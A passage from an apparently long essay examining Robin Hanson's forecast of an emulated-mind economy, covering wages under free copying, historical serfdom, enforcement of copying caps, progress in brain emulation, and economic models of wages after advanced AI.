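| The clans form a cartel and stop at 5 million | 5 million | $30,000 | $20,000 | The clans, until outsiders enter |

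The surplus per em rises only when something limits the number of copies. Changing who owns the ems only changes who gets the same $1,000, unless the new owner also decides to make fewer of them.

Redistribution has the same problem while copying is free. Suppose the state gives $5,000 a year to every lawyer who owns herself. A copy can then get by on a wage of $6,000, so lenders fund more copies until there are 25 million lawyers, each with $1,000 left over as before. Clients benefit because they get almost twice as much legal work for the same money.

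Abolishing the market wouldn't be enough to prevent the poverty either. A planner who made another lawyer whenever her work was worth more than her hardware cost would stop at 15 million lawyers, more than there would be under a market. The planner could still pay them well by charging clients more, but only if the lawyers couldn't then copy themselves.

So free copying is the main cause of the poverty, and Hanson is right that capitalism isn't needed to produce it. But markets affect how quickly the poverty arrives, because lenders pay for a new copy as soon as they expect a profit. This gives some support to Marx's complaint that Malthus mistook a feature of an economic system for a law of nature.

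A cap creates a surplus, but whether the ems get it depends on how the law assigns the permits. If the government gives each permit to the em who uses it, she keeps the full $20,000. If investors own the permits, ems who want to run will bid up the rent to about $19,000 and have $1,000 left, just as they would if computers were scarce.

### Why slavery might not pay

Hanson expects slavery to be mostly unprofitable under free copying, because owning an em brings in so little. The economist Evsey Domar made the same argument about serfdom in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). In a crowded country where free workers earn only subsistence, owning them is pointless, and Domar wrote that "they become free provided they stay poor". He used a shortage of labour to explain why Russian peasants, who were free to move before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. Moscow paid its soldiers in land, which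 was worth little without people to farm it, and peasants were leaving for the newly conquered country along the Volga. The state therefore took away their right to leave.

By Domar's reasoning, an owner keeps slaves as long as he saves more on wages than he loses because they work less well than free people. Applied to the em lawyer, who costs $10,000 to run, this gives:

| Situation | What a free em lawyer earns | Loss of output at which slavery stops paying |
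|---|---|---|
| The first few ems | $150,000 | 93 per cent |
| The top of Hanson's range for settled wages | $40,000 | 75 per cent |
| Copies capped at 5 million | $30,000 | 67 per cent |
| Free copying, once wages have fallen | $11,000 | 9 per cent |

Hanson's claim therefore holds up well if wages are 10 per cent above cost, but not if they are four times cost, which he also calls near subsistence. Slavery is most tempting at the beginning, when an em is cheap to run but can still charge what a human lawyer charges. Caplan worried about the same period in Econlib (2016), because humans would still control the copying. Hanson answers that the first ems would be volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, so for that period he relies on the law rather than low profits.

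On Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes several degrees of ownership. An owner may direct everything a slave does and threaten pain, as on a galley, or may leave the slave some discretion and income. A creditor may let the worker choose her own job as long as she repays the loan. Hanson thinks that most em jobs are too complex for the harshest arrangement, and that for ems' owners "debt should be good enough". An em who runs short of money can run more slowly instead of selling herself. But an em who has to repay a lender for the machine she runs on may have little freedom in practice, even if no one legally owns her.

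Low wages also don't discourage people who keep slaves for reasons other than profit. Domar noted that slavery might persist in a poor society for prestige, and Prisco, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, warned that some people would torture uploads for fun.

Hanson also uses the argument to oppose laws meant to help ems. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that an em costs $10 a year to run and that regulation keeps the wage at $100. Criminals would then be tempted to copy ems against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working. Letting wages fall would leave criminals with almost nothing to steal, and he thinks this is a far more robust protection than searching for the computers.

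### Serfdom after the Black Death

Europe after the Black Death offers some evidence on whether scarce labour leads to bondage. The plague killed tens of millions of people between 1347 and 1352 and made workers scarce in many places. English landlords responded much as Domar's argument predicts. They charged impossibly high fees for permission to leave the manor, and Parliament passed laws to hold wages down. But the peasants rebelled or ran away, by 1400 the landlords had plainly failed, and serfdom in England died out. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain the outcome in England. East of the Elbe, by contrast, lords gradually took away the freedom of peasants who had been among the freest in Europe.

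In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, the historian Robert Brenner argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome. Villages in much of western Germany had fought their lords over common land for generations and won written charters, and many elected their own magistrates. In the east, lords had organised the settlement of the land, most villages had a single lord, and the village head often still served him. Catalan lords also tried to tighten serfdom, but the peasants raised armies and won their freedom in 1486.

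Brenner also disputed that poverty before industry was simply natural. He cited the historian M. M. Postan's estimate that lords took about half of what unfree peasants produced, and added that they put hardly any of it back into the land. On his account, peasants were poor partly because of what their lords took, and harvests failed partly because so little was invested in the soil. This is a good reason to doubt that the long history of subsistence living shows what people will earn whatever their institutions.

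Brenner's argument can be extended to ems. If a cap on copying made em labour scarce, the gains might go to the ems or to people who found ways to control them, depending on how well the ems could organise. Hanson's clans, which share a reputation and negotiate for their members, might be better at organising than any medieval village was.

However, the comparison fails for an em economy without a cap, because the plague made workers scarce and free copying makes them abundant. That abundance leaves no surplus for even a very well organised clan to share out. An employer can replace an em in minutes, whereas a lord who lost his peasants might wait a generation for new ones. Peasants could also run away, but an em may be unable to leave the computer it runs on unless somebody lets it.

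Pollen records also complicate Brenner's account. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, compared pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands before and after the plague, because abandoned fields stop producing cereal pollen. They found devastation in some regions and little or no effect in others, and their results for Poland match historians' accounts of economic growth there. East and west therefore didn't suffer the same shock, which weakens Brenner's comparison. It also makes a plague-induced labour shortage a less convincing explanation for serfdom in Poland.

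In *Was Domar Right?*, the economic historians Klein and Ogilvie studied data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia and found that lords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land. This supports Hanson's warning that higher wages make coercion more tempting. But workers and their governments can sometimes defeat attempts at coercion, as they did in England and Catalonia.

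### Ten thousand hidden workers

Any law that raised ems' pay would have to be enforced against people who could profit from breaking it. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Each upload's hardware costs $1 a year, but regulation has raised the legal wage to $100. John can pay $1,000,000 a year for legal workers, or he can make 10,000 copies of himself and pay $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers.

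John's copies share his ambitions and would probably not report him. Hanson thought the authorities might therefore have to either inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently or accurately estimate how many people it takes to make each product, so they could spot firms that report too few workers.

Hanson offered this example in reply to Hughes, who had pointed out that employers already evade minimum wage laws by paying in cash, but argued that this was no reason to give up regulating work. Hughes agreed that the laws he wanted would reduce the number of uploads. He compared them to laws that make parents send their children to school instead of to work in fields and factories. Those laws turned children from cheap labour into an expensive luxury, so parents had less economic reason to have more of them.

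Hughes also expected enforcement to get cheaper. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his commute in Connecticut but had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeding driver would take about ten times as many police officers, whereas a tracker in each car could do it automatically. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the limit enforced, and Hughes suspected they would raise it to the 80 miles an hour that people actually drove. Better technology might likewise let voters choose how strictly to control copying, though Hughes conceded that democracies can spend heavily on policing and destroy liberties unwisely.

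Hughes's only reply to the example was to agree that enforcement would need global governance, to prevent what Hanson called "free wage zones". Hanson later told io9 that the em economy would blossom in the few places that adopted ems quickly, and that those places would soon dominate the world. If two regions start out equal, and one doubles its economy every month while the other, slowed by its regulations, takes two months, the first will be 64 times as large after a year. A copying law could therefore fail if even one region stayed outside it, so enforcing it may require something like Bostrom's singleton.

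### How much policing a law would need

Hanson's calculation is a strong argument against a wage floor of a hundred times the cost of hardware, but few people would need to ask for that much. He told Hughes that he found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times their natural level, and concluded that uploads would remain very poor by today's standards, though they wouldn't have to pay today's prices. The cap in the lawyer example raises the wage less than threefold, well within Hanson's limit, and gives each lawyer twenty times as much left over.

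A smaller gap between the legal and the natural wage also makes cheating less tempting. Suppose the fine for hiding 10,000 workers is $2 million. At a legal wage of $100, John saves $990,000 a year by cheating, so inspectors have to catch about half of all cheats each year to make cheating unprofitable. If the legal wage is $3, he saves $20,000, and catching one in a hundred is enough.

Hughes's rule that uploads must spend 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves would be even less tempting to evade, because a clan that ignored it could undercut honest clans by only 30 per cent. That is still a large advantage in a competitive market, and cheats would spread if nobody caught them.

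To count copies, even a modest law would need inspectors who could look inside private computers, where they might also see people's thoughts and memories. *The Age of Em* warns that regulating copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. But Hanson also suggests that police could use spurs to search private information and report only violations of the law. A spur could search a data centre, report whether it had found illegal copies, and then end, along with its memory of everything else it had seen. This would make inspections much less intrusive, as long as people could trust whoever ran the spurs, but it would still be dangerous to give one authority access to every computer in the world.

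Some of this policing would be necessary even without a cap. In 1994 Hanson worried that pirates might steal a single copy of an upload and force millions of its copies to work as slaves, so a government that took em slavery seriously would have to look for hidden computers anyway. Higher wages would give pirates more reason to do this, but only the extra policing that a copying law requires should count against it.

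### The lives a cap prevents

In the lawyer example, a cap of five million means that 8.6 million lawyers never exist. Hanson counts this against the cap. Hughes did not, because he thought that only existing people have rights.

Even for someone who shares Hanson's view, the harm done by the cap depends on whether it can rise. If clients' spending doubled every month, the government could double the number of permits every month, and the wage would stay at $30,000. The profession would always be smaller than under free copying, reaching 13.6 million lawyers about six weeks later. The cap might also slow the whole economy, but many of the missing lives would be delayed instead of prevented. Once growth stopped, as Hanson expects it eventually must, the shortfall would become permanent.

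Hughes's rule about free time mostly avoids this objection, because it would give ems leisure without reducing their numbers, as long as clients spent as much as before.

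## Does the forecast hold if AI arrives before brain emulation?

Laws about em wages and leisure matter only if ems do the work. Hanson assumes they will, because he expects brain emulation to arrive while every other kind of AI is less than halfway to human ability. Employers would then want ems for a long time. In his book, the em economy doubles many times before anyone writes AI software as capable as a person. Hanson lists faster progress in AI among about a dozen variations on his main scenario and discusses it only briefly.

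### Less than halfway

The assumption rests on an informal survey. In a talk about the book, Hanson, a former AI researcher, described asking people with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human ability the field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent and had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability, and would get between a quarter and a half of the way there in the century or so he allows for ems to arrive.

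The pace didn't last. By late 2026, AI systems built without any brain scans often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. "Halfway" is hard to define because nobody has agreed how to weigh a theorem against a plumbing repair. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that walking over uneven ground takes a machine a great deal of computing, though people find it effortless. But Hanson's ems mostly work in virtual offices, and in office work AI has passed halfway on any reasonable scale. Even on an optimistic estimate, the first human em is about two decades away, which gives AI more time to improve.

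### How far brain emulation has come

That estimate comes from Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Schons found the idea absurd in 2023. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had just estimated that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and require at least $7 billion of human proofreading. He now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and trace the connections with ordinary light microscopes. They can also label each neuron with its own colour, and new software has cut the proofreading about eightyfold.

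Scientists have so far completed such maps, called connectomes, for ten worms and two fruit flies, but a map alone doesn't make a working brain. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons. Activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

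In the same year, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. They simulated five minutes of brain activity at a 120th of normal speed. They largely guessed the wiring, extrapolating from a scan of one author's head that was far too coarse to show single cells. The experiment showed that computers can handle that many neurons, but it is very little evidence about whether anyone can copy a person.

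*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the report that Schons led, names a lack of data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal, and the best attempt captured half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes. Hanson also thought that models of brain cells were the least certain of his three technologies. If the models come last, he expects a sudden change that surprises people, because the computers and scanners will already be ready.

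Schons expects a good emulation of an insect or small fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. The field has disappointed people before. According to an article published with State of Brain Emulation 2025, the European Union's Human Brain Project had roughly €1 billion for a decade, and several goals it took over from an earlier project proved harder than expected.

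Hanson's estimate of roughly a century therefore still looks reasonable. The bigger problem for him is that Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. Hanson's economy copies particular people because they are already unusually able and driven. Somebody would have to raise and teach a generic emulation first, though employers could then copy a single success as often as they liked.

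### What an em would cost to run

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates the cost of running an em. Its author worked out many of the figures with the help of an AI model, and they are rough. One em would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its trillions of synapses in memory. Renting those chips costs about $40,000 an hour.

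The em could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. This design could not reach the speed of Hanson's typical em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, because even at a hundred times human speed each step of the simulation would have to finish in about the time a single message takes to cross the network and return. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems, while Hanson imagines billions or trillions.

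But computing gets cheaper. The em lawyer in the wage example costs $10,000 a year, or a little over a dollar an hour. Computing would have to become between 7,000 and 35,000 times cheaper to reach that figure. If prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's cautious growth model, this takes 25 to 30 years. The cost could therefore reach Hanson's range not long after the first human ems appear, so hardware costs alone don't rule out his forecast.

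But the same cheap chips would run AI. The 20,000 chips that support one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo concludes that ems are unlikely ever to compete with AI for mental work, because evolution shaped the brain under tight physical limits and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

Engineers might narrow the gap by training a much smaller network to imitate an em. One well-known estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's mental work is about a thousandth of what a detailed simulation uses. The author guesses that such a network could reproduce a few seconds of behaviour with fairly little computing, but is much less confident about the months or years an em would need for a career. Most present simulations can't form memories because they hold the connections between neurons fixed, and an em with that limit couldn't do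 a job like a lawyer's well enough to earn a subsistence wage.

### Why Hanson expects ems to win jobs back

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post he wrote some time after the book, Hanson answers the objection that AI will get there first. He allows that people may lose many jobs to computers before ems arrive, but expects ems to take a lot of them back. He was still speaking about the age of em in 2026, when he gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

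Hanson thinks people are losing mental work to computers partly because their minds are stuck in hardware that doesn't improve. An em runs on the same chips as its rivals, so it competes with them only as software. Mental work is extremely varied, and when tasks vary that much, an old technology usually survives beside the new one, as walking has survived beside cars, trains and planes. Hanson also thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, while programmers build artificial software from separate modules, which is quicker but makes it decay sooner.

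Hanson thinks his book would still be fairly relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. He first put the chance that it will be a useful guide at 5 per cent or more, and later raised his estimate to 80 per cent.

Hanson assumes that no single team will suddenly invent a system that does nearly all mental work better than anything else. He calls the idea of such a sudden invention "pretty crazy". His assumption has partly held up, since several companies have improved their models side by side and none has left the rest far behind. But Hanson also expected general ability to build up slowly out of many specific tools, and now one kind of system drafts contracts, writes code and proves theorems. Engineers also train a language model as a whole instead of assembling it from modules, which makes it rather more like the brain software he admired.

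His point about walking could still be right. Ems might keep the work that AI does badly or that clients insist on giving to a human mind. The memo's author thinks any case for ems must rest on the need for a specific person, with that person's identity and values. That need could support some ems, but it is hard to see how it could support a trillion.

The main scenario in *The Age of Em*, in which ems come first and AI lags far behind, now looks very unlikely. An em economy could still follow AI, and advanced AI might even speed its arrival. According to the memo, AI able to do all intellectual work could produce a human em in six months at best, and more realistically in over a year. But that em would be looking for work in an economy that already had many cheaper AI workers, and Hanson's 80 per cent seems much too high.

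### Copies that never had a brain

Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on brain emulation. He said in his talk that several of his conclusions hold for any robot whose mind is a computer file. Once factories can cheaply make robots that do everything people do, wages fall to the cost of making them, which he puts well below what a human needs to live.

The argument is even simpler for AI. In the 1994 essay, it depended on a lawyer who was willing to be copied and a lender to pay for the copy. An AI company can simply start another copy of its model, since there is no clan that could refuse.

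Hanson's rule for em wages also applies to AI prices. The price of an AI lawyer has to cover its hardware, its share of the training cost, and whatever margin attracts a competitor. If only a few companies can afford to train such a model, they can charge far more than the hardware costs, as the first clan to train an em lawyer could. Competition lowers the price for clients if many companies can afford the training.

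### Barnett's model

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on wages below subsistence, reaches a similar result from a simpler model than Hanson's. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every task they do at work:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y, A, L and K stand for output, technology, labour and capital, as in Hanson's growth model, and W is land, or anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is again what one more worker would add:

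wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless something else grows to make up for it. AGI counts as labour. As an invented example, suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and the wage starts at $50,000.

| What grows | Wage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Labour, a hundredfold | $7,900 |
| Labour and capital, a hundredfold | $31,500 |
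| Labour and capital, a millionfold | $12,600 |

The first row covers the case where AI spreads faster than the factories and roads it works with. Barnett thinks this is possible in the short run, because the world's supply of computing doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. He also warns that this version of the argument could mislead, since AI would help build the railways too.

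In the other two rows, capital keeps up and only land limits the economy. Wages then fall much more slowly, and better technology can offset the loss. A fourfold improvement would bring wages back to $50,000 even in the last row. Barnett therefore thinks wages could keep rising for many years after AGI arrives. But he argues that technology can't improve forever, much as Hanson argues about growth in general. Once the improvements run out, adding more AI lowers wages, with nothing to offset the fall.

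If all workers are human, wages stop falling at human subsistence, because people can't work without food. An AI needs only energy and hardware, so competition can push wages below the cost of a person's food. Barnett accepts the standard reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which they are least far behind. People would therefore have jobs, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on.

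He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are guesses, and the equation doesn't produce dates. In making them, he allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management.

Hanson's reasoning suggests that wages can stay high after AGI only while the chips that run it are scarce enough to rent for as much as a person earns. If an AI can do everything a lawyer does, nobody will pay the lawyer more than the AI costs.

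### Wages that rise before they collapse

Barnett's AGI arrives all at once, but Korinek and Suh have machines take over work gradually, as Hanson did in his model with a continuous range of jobs. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Each year machines can handle slightly harder tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

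A small case of their model has one worker, nine machines, and tasks that depend on each other quite strongly (an elasticity of substitution of one half). If machines can do a share s of the tasks, output up to a certain point is:

Y = 1 ÷ (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
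| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70 per cent | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80 per cent | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90 per cent | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 10.0 | 1.0 |

At first automation helps the worker, who can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Once about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, the wage starts to fall because fewer tasks still need the worker. At 90 per cent, labour is no longer scarce and the worker earns the same as a machine, even though a tenth of the tasks still need a human.

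Labour stays scarce for longer when there are more machines per worker. With 99 machines for each worker, it stays scarce until 99 per cent of tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. If enough tasks always remain for people, wages can rise for ever. Korinek and Suh note that the human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to expect that machines will eventually be able to do every task.

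They simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Output grows up to ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case, and wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. An early fall in wages would therefore be poor evidence that the permanent collapse had begun.

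Some of their extensions apply directly to Hanson's forecast. Scarce minerals or land worsen the outlook for wages, as in Barnett's model. Automating research improves it, at least for a time, because it raises the return on every input, including labour. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

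A paper co-written by Konrad Kording, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, models an economy with an intelligence sector and a physical one. In this model, output and wages level off even if the amount of AI grows without limit. This is a good objection to the view that software alone will bring about Hanson's economy, but it is much weaker if AI also learns to run robots that factories can mass-produce.

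Hanson was unusual among economists when he began writing about this subject. In September 2026 the US National Bureau of Economic Research published a volume on it, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). A summary of a talk by Korinek, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, gives a history very like Hanson's, in which land was the bottleneck for most of the past and people were easily replaced, until industry made people the bottleneck. AI may end that, and no economic law requires technology to create new jobs.

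### When the poor are human

Hanson's em lawyer earns $11,000 and decides how to spend the $1,000 left after hardware costs. Today's AI systems draw no wage and own nothing. If AI copies replaced the 13.6 million em lawyers at the same cost, clients would still spend $150 billion a year, and $136 billion would still go to hardware. The remaining $14 billion or so would go to the companies that own the AI. The million human lawyers lose their income in both cases.

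If AI arrives first, Hanson's world loses most of its moral case. He can weigh a trillion ems who are glad to exist against whatever humans lose. If AI systems have no experiences, only cheaper goods and the owners' gains are left to justify that loss. If they do have experiences, they are unpaid workers whose owners have shaped what they want, which is close to the willing slaves that Bostrom feared.

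It also changes what poverty means, because an em who runs short of money can run more slowly, while a human still has to eat. When Hanson raised the danger of starvation in his talk, he said only that some societies had looked after such people in the past and some hadn't. Barnett is more hopeful because investments, welfare and charity could keep people comfortable, though he doesn't rule out that humans will lose their property as well.

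Hanson's insurance scheme suits this future better than it suits the age of em. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* he suggests defining the disaster precisely, for instance as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. A fund splits each share it holds into two tickets, one that becomes the share if the disaster happens by a set date and one that becomes the share if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second. He reckons that if the risk is 1 per cent a year, insuring a $30,000 job costs about $300 a year, which buys only one year's pay. That would be enough to live on if the economy then doubled every year, because a worker could spend $30,000 annually and still have $30,000 left. With ordinary growth, the money would soon run out.

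The left-wing critics would also have to change their demands, because Hughes's limits on working hours would not help software that doesn't get tired. But several of Hanson's best answers to Hughes would fail too, since a tax on AI companies would fall on shareholders rather than on ems near subsistence, and a cap on AI copies would reduce output without preventing lives that might have been worth living. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but that the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output. One proposal discussed on Justified Posteriors is a "Digital Dividend", a cash payment to a broad section of the public funded by a small tax on the digital sector. Hanson's warning about places that stay outside the rules still applies, since AI companies can move to wherever taxes are lowest.

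Marxists could complain that Hanson imagined a future in which workers no longer have bodies but still earn wages. If AI owned as property does the work instead, wages end but private ownership continues. The dispute then shifts from how employers treat workers to who holds the shares, and Hughes's old suggestion of giving shares to everyone becomes the central proposal.

Voters would need enough power to get it passed. The economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could concentrate power worldwide and undermine vital political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. Workers won many of their past gains by threatening to strike, and people whose labour nobody needs can't make that threat.
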